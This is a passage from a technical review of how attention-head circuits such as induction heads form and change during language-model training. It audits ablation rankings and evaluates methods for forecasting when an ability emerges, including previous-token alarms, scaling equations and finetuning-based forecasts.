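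Even the strongest early heads can weaken later in training. The two most selective induction heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint had selectivity scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In the ordinary model trained by Şahin and colleagues, many heads' prefix-matching scores also peak suddenly and then decline.

#### What happens to the heads that drop out

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu ablated former induction heads at the final checkpoint and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

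| Heads removed | Their final pattern | Change in induction accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads in Pythia | Attention sink | +0.3 |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| One OLMoE head that never did induction | Duplicate-token head | −3.2 |

Removing the three Pythia heads caused a 10.2-point drop when induction first formed, but by the end of training they had become attention sinks and no longer mattered. In OLMoE, a former induction head became a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token (A) rather than the token that followed it (B). Removing this head cut the model's accuracy by about two thirds, from a baseline of only 4.8%. The induction screen gives it a selectivity of 1 and would discard it.

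Xu explains the result by describing duplicate detection as a step in induction, but in the standard account the induction head needs only the previous-token head's help. A duplicate-token head would fit better with the alternative algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention, in which the model finds the position of A and then looks one place further on. The ablations show that these heads matter, but not what they do. OLMoE is the only model in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads, and Xu ablated just one of them individually, so it's unclear how common this is.

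Anyone who tracks a circuit through training should therefore repeat the screen at every checkpoint and keep ablating the heads that drop out. Counting heads isn't enough, because the total can stay fairly stable while the heads themselves change. In OLMoE, the number of heads that attend mainly to the current token rose only from 37 to 44, even though 22 heads left the group and 29 joined.

### Judging a signal in hindsight

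Xu checked whether effective rank rises before induction selectivity only in heads from the final circuits. The rise isn't specific to those heads, since effective rank also rose and then fell in heads that acquired the induction pattern and later lost it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that effective rank rises early in 40 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads, including all three that end up in the induction circuit. The signal would look perfectly reliable to someone who checked only those three heads, but using it during training to predict which heads would join the circuit would give 40 predictions, of which only three (7.5%) would be right. Nobody has published the actual number of heads with an early rise.

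#### A test with the question fixed in advance

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, avoided this problem by writing down the questions before downloading any checkpoints. One was whether the weights of the head that becomes the previous-token head look unusual before it starts to attend to the previous token.

Li studied models with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. For every rotation frequency $t$, the head's query and key weights define a complex matrix $M_t$. The difference between its scores for two positions at the same distance $\Delta$ in opposite directions is

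$$\text{score}(\Delta) - \text{score}(-\Delta) = \sum_t 2\sin(\Delta\theta_t)\; n^\top \mathrm{Im}(M_t)\, n$$

where $\theta_t$ is the rotation per position, $n$ is a token's vector and $\mathrm{Im}(M_t)$ is the imaginary part of the matrix. A head with a large imaginary part can easily distinguish the token before from the token after. The share of the imaginary part is about 0.5 for random weights, and Li ranked all heads by this share at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M.

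At step 512, the future previous-token head already gave 0.37 of its attention to the previous token, but it ranked only at the 3rd or 4th percentile. By step 1,000, its attention to the previous token had risen to 0.95 and its rank to between the 90th and 99th percentile. Its weights didn't reliably distinguish it from other heads before it formed. The signature seems to have appeared together with the behavior, though the checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether one came slightly earlier. This is evidence against only one set of weight measurements, from one head in each of two related models, so it doesn't rule out other precursors.

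The signature isn't necessary for the behavior either. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that pushed the imaginary part to almost zero. The models took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction but still learned it, using previous-token heads without the signature. A monitor that checked only for the signature would have missed these heads. On a related measure, the strongest previous-token heads typically rank between the 79th and 89th percentile in models with rotary encoding, but between the 14th and 26th in models that represent position in other ways.

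The evidence for induction heads is slightly more encouraging. Şahin and colleagues took the output of one layer at step 5,000, which contained previous-token information, and inserted it into an untrained copy of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were also among the five strongest in the trained model. The starting weights may therefore partly determine which heads learn induction. But the experiment needs activations from a model that has already learned to track previous tokens, so it can't serve as an early warning in this form.

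### Scores that make a ranking look better

Xu evaluates rankings by precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ heads that have a recognisable attention pattern. A head counts if it has any of the six standard patterns, whether or not the ability depends on it.

In Pythia 410M, the top 30 miss most of the induction heads, but precision doesn't reflect this. They include only three of the 11 induction heads that Xu counts in the whole model, compared with five of the five or six in the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Precision for the top 30 is nearly the same in both models, at 90% in Pythia 410M and 93% in the GPT-2-style model.

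Precision at $k$ needs a baseline too. Xu writes that at least 70% of the heads in Pythia 410M are attention sinks, which count as a recognisable pattern. Choosing heads at random would therefore give an average precision of at least 70%, so the 81% that Xu reports for the top 80 is at most 11 percentage points better than chance.

The same paper reports another score that is high by definition. Xu recommends discarding heads with an induction selectivity below 2 before further tests, and reports that this keeps 100% of the heads with a selectivity of at least 10, which any cutoff below 10 would also do. The filter should instead be tested on whether it keeps every head that ablation shows to be important, including duplicate-token heads.

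Weak controls can also exaggerate results. For IOI in OLMo, Xu first compared the heads that attend to the wrong name with a single random group of heads. Removing the random group raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the chosen heads' advantage infinite. With ten random groups, removing a group lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. The chosen heads still mattered far more than random ones, but the ratio between their effects fell to 4.8.

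### Auditing a ranking

A researcher can find many of these problems by comparing the cheap ranking with an ablation ranking at one checkpoint. They should settle the cheap ranking, the length of the list and the size of effect that counts as important before starting the ablations. It is also worth testing the ablation code for the error that Huang found.

The numbers in the following table are invented to show the calculation. For each of a model's eight heads, the table gives the drop in the right answer's log-probability when that head is removed. A head counts as important if the drop is at least 0.2 nats.

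| Head | Cheap rank | Drop when removed (nats) | Ablation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| D | 4 | −0.10 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 0.01 | 7 |
| G | 7 | 0.60 | 2 |
| H | 8 | 0.08 | 4 |

Heads B, C and G are important. The top four heads in the cheap ranking include B and C but not G, so its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/4. These scores are less impressive than they look, because half of all random lists of four would contain at least two of the three important heads.

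Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a head's two ranks and there are $n$ heads without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 84}{8 \times 63} = 0$$

The cheap ranking is therefore uncorrelated with the ablation ranking overall. The correlation can mislead on its own, because it gives heads A and F, whose effects differ by 0.01 nats, the same weight as heads that matter. In a real model, most heads have small effects on any one task, so noise in their order can lower the correlation even when the ranking gets the important heads right. Recall is the better measure for someone who wants to find a circuit, provided they compare it with the recall of random lists.

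*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks attention heads by three scores, one of which is similarity to human brain recordings. It then removes heads in the order of each ranking and plots accuracy as more are removed. Similarity to brain recordings has little correlation with the effects of activation patching, and removing heads in that order lowers accuracy the least. The plot shows whether a ranking works at each number of removed heads, instead of only at one chosen cut-off.

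#### When there are too many components

In the earlier example of a model with a billion parameters, ablating all 128 heads at one checkpoint takes about 0.007% of training compute, so a researcher studying a single ability doesn't need to sample. Sampling becomes useful when there are thousands of neurons or dozens of abilities to test. The researcher then ablates every component the ranking selected and a random sample of the rest, because testing only the selected components can't show whether important ones were left out.

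Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and 20 of the top 50 are important. Among 95 neurons drawn at random from the other 950, two are important. This suggests that the ranking missed about 20 important neurons, for a recall of $20/(20+20) = 50\%$. With only two hits in the sample, though, the true recall could plausibly be from about 20% to 90%. A larger random sample would improve the estimate more than checking further neurons near the top of the list.

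Removing components one at a time still misses those with backups. To find them, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) removes 256 random groups of 32 heads, one group at a time, and estimates each head's contribution from the results. Because removing so many heads at once can damage the model in general, it repeats the test with 1,024 groups of eight.

Ablating smaller groups does less general damage but rarely removes a head together with its backup. In a model with 128 heads, about 16 of the 256 large groups would contain any given pair, compared with only three or four of the 1,024 small ones. Random groups can therefore show that a ranking has missed something, but a researcher still has to ablate the suspected heads separately and together to confirm which ones back each other up, then repeat the audit at a later checkpoint in case their roles have changed.

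## Forecasting an onset before it happens

If a model first passes a test at step 6,000, the test can detect the ability only from that step on. A forecast must predict the time of onset before it happens. Three numbers measure its quality. Lead time is the number of training steps or tokens between the forecast and the onset. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the method forecasts an onset but the ability never appears. Coverage is the share of runs whose onset falls inside the forecast interval, so 90% intervals should contain about nine onsets in ten.

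Each number is easy to inflate if the others are ignored. An alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time, but it also goes off in every run where the capability never emerges. An interval as long as the run always contains the onset. An alarm that fires at the moment of onset ranks the runs perfectly by onset time, but leaves no time to react.

### A date computed from the training settings

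One kind of forecast needs no measurements during training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). They followed the highest prefix-matching score among each model's heads, fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the onset. Their date therefore marks the start of the rise. The number of updates before that point is roughly

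$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed to reach the onset by 23%, but each update processes twice as many tokens, so the model needs 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by 35% and increases the number of tokens by 30%.

The researchers fitted the equation to 35 models, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found no significant effect of model size. Fitting the equation to four fifths of the models and predicting updates for the rest gave $R^2$ values between 0.77 and 0.93, which is good. The predicted and observed onsets have a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens, but this overstates the fit. Tokens are updates times $B \times C$, and that product appears on both sides of the comparison, so the two would correlate even if the equation predicted updates poorly.

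For Pythia, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts an onset near step 400. That is at least 100 steps too early, because Howe found almost no induction at step 512 (a prefix-matching score of 0.019).

The equation also predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings, so it can't distinguish seeds with early onsets from those with late ones. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of the onset across seeds ranged from about 2% to 16%. The equation doesn't include the learning rate either, which was the same for all the models they trained themselves.

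#### Whether induction forms at all

The training data affect whether induction forms more than when it forms. Aoyama and colleagues describe the data by frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability, how often such a token has the same successor as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (A and E) have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

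They trained 60 models on text generated with different values of the two and fitted a boundary between success and failure:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.38}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.37, but in the actual models 0.3 was enough, while 0.2 was not. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made induction rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began.

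### Finetuning a model that can't do the task yet

An older method forecasts abilities that a model doesn't yet show when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measure progress by pretraining loss instead of steps, because checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss score about equally well. They model accuracy as flat until the loss $L$ falls below some value $E$, and rising in a straight line after that:

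$$\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where $A$ is the slope and $B$ is the score from guessing. If they first finetune each checkpoint on examples of the task, accuracy starts to rise at a higher loss, which means earlier in pretraining. More finetuning examples move this point earlier still. With $D$ examples, it follows

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To forecast the onset without finetuning, the researchers extrapolate the curve down to the handful of examples that fit into an ordinary prompt.

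Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true onset. When they withheld the later checkpoints, the method still worked on MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the onset. On the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained with about half. They note that OpenAI had forecast performance across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had.

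An error of 0.1 nats in a forecast can mean a large difference in model size. One forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, was that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. Reaching that loss was estimated to require about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger model to check the forecast on. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would change the required size by a factor of two to three.

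The larger models learned all four benchmarks, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The method also takes far more compute than reading a signal from a checkpoint, because it finetunes many copies of the model. Its advantage is that nobody has to know which circuit produces the ability.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seeds

Howe tries to forecast the onset separately for each run, using a signal that takes little compute. The 30 two-layer transformers described earlier have the same settings and training language, so Aoyama and colleagues' equation would predict the same onset step for all of them. By Howe's 2-nat test, their onsets range from step 5,650 to step 7,400.

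The alarm goes off when any head in the first layer reaches a previous-token score of 0.10, meaning it gives an average of a tenth of its attention to the preceding token. Runs with an earlier alarm almost always had an earlier onset (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the onset, which is about 15% of the training time up to the onset, and the lead ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps.

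Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the threshold (2.077) that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps. In at least one run the alarm came 25 steps after the onset. The published times are multiples of 25 steps, so 50 steps is probably two evaluations. The loss alarm therefore detects onsets rather than forecasting them, a difference that the correlation alone doesn't show. Howe had planned to judge the alarms by correlation alone, and reports this as a mistake.

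The models also got slightly better at copying before the sudden improvement, but the timing of that early gain didn't help rank the runs (correlation −0.03).

### Runs in which the ability can't form

The 30 runs all learned induction, so they can't produce a false alarm. Howe therefore trained 15 blocked runs as controls, built so that induction can't form. A run that merely ends before the onset isn't a suitable control, because its alarm might have proved right with more training. Ten of the blocked runs used the same language without any repeated sequences, so induction wouldn't have improved prediction. The other five had repetition but only one layer, which isn't enough for the standard induction circuit.

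None of the 15 runs triggered the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, each run's highest previous-token score was between 0.036 and 0.061. Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form anyway and trigger the alarm. The heads didn't form because each token in this language depends only on the one before it, so earlier tokens don't help predict the next one unless sequences repeat.

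In ordinary text, by contrast, information about whether "New" came before "York" helps a model predict the next token. Howe therefore designed a second language, the trap, in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so previous-token heads are useful even if induction is impossible. Howe then trained ten more blocked runs.

| Alarm | First language | Trap language |
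|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token score and early copying gain together | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The original alarm went off in every blocked run in the trap language, between steps 650 and 4,400. Requiring a small gain in copying at the same evaluation removed all of these false alarms. The copying gain alone isn't reliable either, because it briefly set off a premature alarm in two of the ten unblocked runs.

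In the ten unblocked runs, the combined alarm predicted the order of the onsets correctly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. This is hard to reconcile with Howe's conclusion from the first language that early behaviour carries no information about timing. A combined alarm goes off when the later of its two signals crosses its threshold. Previous-token heads form early in the trap language, so the later signal was probably the copying gain. If so, early behaviour did predict the onset in that language. Publishing the step at which each signal crossed its threshold would show which came later.

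### From an alarm to an interval

To turn an alarm into an interval, Howe uses split-conformal calibration, which sets the width from past errors. Howe calibrated on 15 of the 30 runs and tested on the others. The forecast for each run is the alarm step plus 975, and its error is the distance from the true onset. For a 90% interval, the standard procedure sorts the calibration errors and takes the one at position

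$$\lceil 0.9 \times (15+1) \rceil = 15$$

which is the largest. Suppose that a sixteenth run comes from the same source as these 15. Each of the 16 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with a probability of only 1/16. This argument makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does require the new run to be of the same kind.

The resulting interval runs from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It is 300 steps wide, much narrower than the 1,750 steps needed to cover all 30 onsets without an alarm, and it contained the onset in all 15 test runs. Howe acknowledges that the calibration wasn't blind. The interval's midpoint, 975 steps, is also the median lead of all 30 runs, so the test runs may have influenced its placement.

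Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs with changed settings, scoring each set once. The last column gives the lowest true coverage compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Onsets inside the interval | True coverage at least |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, 15 remaining seeds | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| New language of the same type | 9 of 10 | 61% |

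There were no false alarms in the three blocked runs that accompanied each of the two blind tests. These results are good evidence that the interval remains reliable under modest changes, but there are too few runs to show that it reaches 90% coverage.

### When the training recipe changes

An alarm that works on one kind of run can fail on another. Howe had already seen this in 466 grokking runs. In networks that classify handwritten digits, a forecaster built from several features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with few false alarms. When Howe tested it on runs with a training change that separated weight size from the network's progress, the warning time collapsed. The change disrupted the features that had prevented false alarms. A simpler probe kept its warning time but was more prone to false alarms.

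Another probe, which needed no labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On fresh runs, it raised false alarms and mostly detected Howe's change to the training rather than the approach of generalisation.

The 975-step offset for induction had a similar weakness. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Both changes slow down training as a whole, so Howe looked at the ratio instead. Across 80 runs from all of the language-model experiments, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the onset, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by these fractions gives

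$$t_{\text{onset}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}, \qquad 1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \le t_{\text{onset}} \le 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the rule predicts an onset near step 5,950, with an interval of 5,550 to 6,800. The fixed offset would give an interval of 5,825 to 6,125.

The new interval is therefore about four times as wide. For the original 30 runs, it is only modestly narrower than their full 1,750-step onset range, so it adds little for someone who already has runs with the same settings. It is more useful for a new configuration whose onset range is unknown. Howe tested it blind at a new learning rate, and all five onsets fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, but five runs are too few to rule out a true coverage of 55%.

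No one knows why the ratio is so stable. Howe suggests that induction competes with other things the model could learn, and that this competition lengthens the whole process proportionally, but hasn't tested this.

The result also raises doubts about how widely the equation for training settings applies. According to Aoyama and colleagues, halving the batch size should multiply the number of updates before the onset by 1.29. If the onset in Howe's models moved in proportion to the gap, it moved by a factor of about 2.35. The exponents probably depend on the data or on other settings.

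### How much zero false alarms can prove

Howe describes the false-alarm rate as "certified" because the appropriate alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs. That word is too strong. If the true rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Blocked runs without a false alarm | True rate could be as high as |
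|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe considers an alarm acceptable if its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, but 33 runs are too few to show that an alarm meets this limit. At a rate of 9%, a developer monitoring 100 abilities, ten of which were going to appear, would get about eight false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

The calculation is also generous because it treats all 33 runs as draws from one population. They include easy cases, namely one-layer models and runs in a language where previous-token heads have no other use. The ten runs in the trap language are the most demanding, and on their own they are consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. The previous-token alarm made no errors on 10 blocked runs without repetition, but failed on all ten in the trap language. More runs without repetition would not have revealed the problem, so variety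 among the blocked runs matters at least as much as their number.

### One early head or thirty

The alarm depends on previous-token heads forming before induction. Howe checked this order on public checkpoints and found it in Pythia and in both generations of OLMo. In the first generation of OLMo, the strongest previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, but the model didn't pass the 2-nat test for induction until 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when the model gained nothing from repetition, and the model passed the test at 21 billion. Howe examined no checkpoint in between, so the gap between the previous-token signal and induction in OLMo 2 could be anything up to 20 billion tokens.

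Xu seems to find the reverse. In OLMo 1B, three induction heads are present at 23 billion tokens, but the previous-token milestone comes at 117 billion.

The two studies measure different things. Howe's signal tracks the single strongest head in the early layers, while Xu's milestone is reached when 30 of the model's 256 heads attend to the previous token at least 30 times as strongly as to the baseline. Induction needs only one suitable previous-token head, so a model can learn it long before 30 heads meet that threshold. Xu's paper gives some support for this explanation, because it also dates the formation of one top previous-token head in each model, and all of these dates fall within the first 2.1% of training. For OLMo 1B, that is at most 64 billion tokens, well before the 30-head milestone. The 124-million-parameter model is also consistent with this explanation, since its first previous-token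 head formed as early as its first induction head by effective rank.

These dates remove the conflict but don't prove that the previous-token head came first in OLMo 1B. Checking that would require plotting the strongest head of each kind at every checkpoint up to 23 billion tokens. The evidence for Howe's order is better in Pythia, where Li's previous-token score at step 512 matches Howe's and Li also found that induction appeared later, by step 1,000.

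Anyone who uses previous-token heads as a warning should therefore track the strongest one, because a count of heads or their average score could stay low until after the onset.

### Obstacles to forecasting other abilities

Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work in a language model for any ability other than induction. Howe could choose the alarm because researchers had found years earlier that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. No such precursor is known for most abilities a developer would want to forecast, and the label-free probe's failure on the grokking runs suggests that a generic signal won't easily replace one.

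The models are also tiny. Howe trained them on artificial languages with a single consumer graphics card. The public checkpoints of larger models confirm only the order of events. They can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because the suites Howe used contain one run per configuration. The repeat runs that Baherwani and colleagues used would help only if they had more checkpoints around the onset.

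Nobody has replicated the study. Howe wrote down the rules and predictions before each experiment, but in a public code repository that Howe controls. Because authors can set the dates of their own entries, registration with a third party would have been stronger evidence that the predictions came first. It is somewhat reassuring that the paper lists many failed predictions, including those in two experiments that broke Howe's main rule.

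Blocked runs would take the most compute for a bigger model. A developer would need 59 of them with no false alarms to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to 5%. For induction in a model like Pythia, each could stop after the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, and all 59 would take about 59% as much compute as one full run. For an ability that appears halfway through training, they would take about as much compute as 30 full runs. The developer would also have to know what to leave out of the data to keep the ability from forming, which is much harder for arithmetic or programming than for repeated sequences.

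## Matching the method to the question and planning a run

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a low-compute probe, and it is often unnecessary. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model can already do a task needs a good test of its outputs, but no internal measurements. For each question, the table lists the adequate method that uses the fewest resources and the evidence an answer requires.

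| Question | Least costly adequate method | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has a named ability appeared? | A test of the model's outputs | Repeated passes, including on cases where the right response omits the behaviour |
| When did it appear? | The same test at saved checkpoints | The last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes |
| In what order do several abilities appear? | A set of tests with fixed pass marks at the same checkpoints | Intervals that don't overlap, in more than one run |
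| Which components produce it? | A screen for a known attention pattern, then ablation of the heads it finds | A larger drop than several random groups cause, and at least one full sweep |
| Are two changes one transition or two? | Both measurements at closely spaced checkpoints | Intervals that don't overlap, or a run with only one of the changes |
| Does it persist? | The output test again, with a new screen of every head | Later passes, and ablation of heads that left the circuit |
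| Will it appear? | For induction, the combined alarm; otherwise, finetuning of early checkpoints | Correct forecasts on new runs and few alarms in blocked runs |
| Has an ability appeared that nobody has named? | No cheap probe answers this | Someone has to find out what changed and write a test |
| Could the model do it after finetuning or with better prompts? | No cheap probe answers this | Tests of finetuned copies and of the best available prompts |

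Howe proposes a minimum standard for any claim of early warning that an ability will appear. Researchers should report lead time alongside correlation, test the false-alarm rate on a minimum number of blocked runs, and finalize the rule before testing it. Howe doesn't claim that the induction alarm works on frontier models.

The best evidence that two changes are separate is a run in which only one of them occurs. For example, the HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues learned tasks from examples in its prompt with little induction, although the two abilities appear together in ordinary models. The dates when the changes appear can settle the question on their own only if the checkpoints are close enough together, as they were for induction and most attention sinks in OLMo 1B.

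Only some kinds of attention head keep their role throughout training. Xu found that the number of attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that became a sink stopped being one. A list of sinks made earlier in training is therefore still reliable, although it will be incomplete. Induction heads do drop out, so an earlier list of them may include heads that no longer matter.

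Besides compute, memory limits and large groups of heads can make it hard to find the right components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* builds its map of Pythia 6.9B by loading the weights piece by piece, but ablation needs the whole model in memory, so the paper has no head ablations for that model. In Pythia 2.8B, the group under study contains 443 of 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few others for a matched control. Removing the group destroyed 108.5% of the benefit from repeated text, but it also raised the loss on natural text by 4.8 nats. With damage that severe, the result is weak evidence of an effect specific to repetition.

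### Questions that no cheap probe answers

Suppose a model learns to read messages in a simple cipher, and nobody has thought to test for this. Researchers would have no labels for training a probe and no attention pattern to screen for. The covariance of losses could reveal the ability only if the fixed set of examples happened to include text in that cipher. A crosscoder might learn a feature that responds to such text, but someone would have to read the passages that activate it and recognise what they have in common.

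If a measure of the whole network jumps, the researcher can run a broad set of prompts through the checkpoints before and after the jump and read the answers that changed most. This takes people's time, and it finds only abilities that the prompts happen to test.

Failing a task with ordinary prompts also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, since a little finetuning may bring it out. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned checkpoints begin to improve on a task earlier in pretraining than prompted ones do. The measured onset therefore depends on how hard the tester tries to elicit the ability. A probe trained to predict prompted scores has the same limitation, because its labels come from those prompts.

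The remedy is to finetune copies of a few checkpoints and test them. Finetuning on 10 million tokens takes about as much compute as 59 passes over Xu's induction test, which is a lot for every checkpoint but reasonable for ten. The test also needs a copy of the untrained network, finetuned the same way, as a control. If the control passes, the ability came from the finetuning data, and the test results can't be used to draw conclusions about pretraining.

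### The order in which abilities appear

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the broadest evidence on the order in which capabilities emerge. It tests 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones on models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running". A composite task might be to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or to translate the Spanish "hola" into English and reverse the letters to get "olleh". The paper's text refers to nine models, but its main comparison includes ten.

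A task's onset is the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a fixed level, which is 80% in the main comparison. Copying and simple pronoun questions come first, followed by changes between upper and lower case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and many of the composite tasks come late or never.

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. It averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. They repeated the calculation for nine models with four other definitions of onset.

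| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

The agreement is much weaker when the pass mark depends on each model's best score. The paper's explanation is that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. For instance, a model whose best accuracy is 10% would "pass" at 5%. This is a good reason to use fixed pass marks, but it may not fully explain the weaker agreement.

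The study gives every task that a model never learns the same date, just after the end of the period it covers. This can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose two models learn only the same five of ten tasks, in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation is then 0.86, although the models match only in which tasks they never learn. The paper doesn't report the correlation among tasks that both models learned. The paper therefore provides good evidence that easy tasks come before hard ones in many models, but weaker evidence for a shared order among the easy tasks or among the hard ones.

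The wide spacing between checkpoints also limits how finely the study can order tasks, and the spacing may be wider than stated in the longest runs. One checkpoint every 20 billion tokens would produce 50 checkpoints over a trillion tokens, but the paper describes about 20 per model.

#### Composite tasks and their parts

If a model learns composite tasks by combining simpler ones, it should learn the simpler ones first. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three before both. The paper lists 38 composite tasks and doesn't explain why there are 76 cases.

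The 71% probably overstates the support for this idea, because ties count as successes and a task the models never learn can't be learned too early. Twelve of the composite tasks end by reversing a word, and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training.

The way the researchers built the tests may partly explain the exceptions. All three composite tasks that emerged before both of their parts involve finding a first letter. The simple test asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tests ask for the first letter of a single word. A model could learn to find the first letter of a word without learning to find the first letter of a sentence. When monitoring a run, a pass on a composite task is therefore weak evidence that the model would pass separate tests of the task's parts.

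#### What the activations predict

The study also tries to predict a composite task's learning curve from the model's activations. For each task, the researchers average the activations at the last token of the prompt, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. They then compare the resulting vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ of two tasks:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

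Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. If $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at time $t$, and $k_c$ lists their similarities to the task $c$ that the researchers left out, the prediction is

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = k_c^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,y_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights moderate. The weights $k_c^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$ don't change over time, so the predicted curve is a fixed mixture of the other tasks' learning curves.

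For 26 composite tasks, the average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When the mixture could include only simple tasks, the average error rose to between 19 and 32 points. The researchers conclude that composite tasks share something in their development that isn't visible in their parts.

$R^2$ is a poor measure here because the study calculates it as a squared correlation, which ignores whether the predicted curve is too high or too low. In OLMo 2 13B, restricting the mixture to simple tasks raised $R^2$ from 0.84 to 0.86, although the error grew from 10 to 24 points. Most learning curves rise, so even an unrelated curve may correlate well with the true one. Comparing the predictions with the plain average of the other tasks' curves would show how much the activations add.

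The method can't forecast an ability that a model doesn't have, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly. It can reconstruct the history of a task that nobody tested during training, but anyone who saved the checkpoints can get that history more reliably by testing them.

More practically, the paper suggests using the tests as a schedule. If a new run learns translation much later than earlier runs did, but its other abilities appear at the usual time, a developer might check the multilingual data. To judge whether translation is late, the developer would first need to know how much the timing varies between seeds.

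### A plan in two tiers

To find out which heads produce an ability, a researcher can read a fingerprint at every checkpoint and ablate every head at only a few. Consider Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads and 154 checkpoints. A full sweep of one checkpoint takes 129 passes over the test data, one for the intact model and one for each head. Sweeping all checkpoints takes $154 \times 129 = 19{,}866$ passes. A fingerprint at all of them and sweeps at ten take

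$$154 + 10 \times 129 = 1{,}444$$

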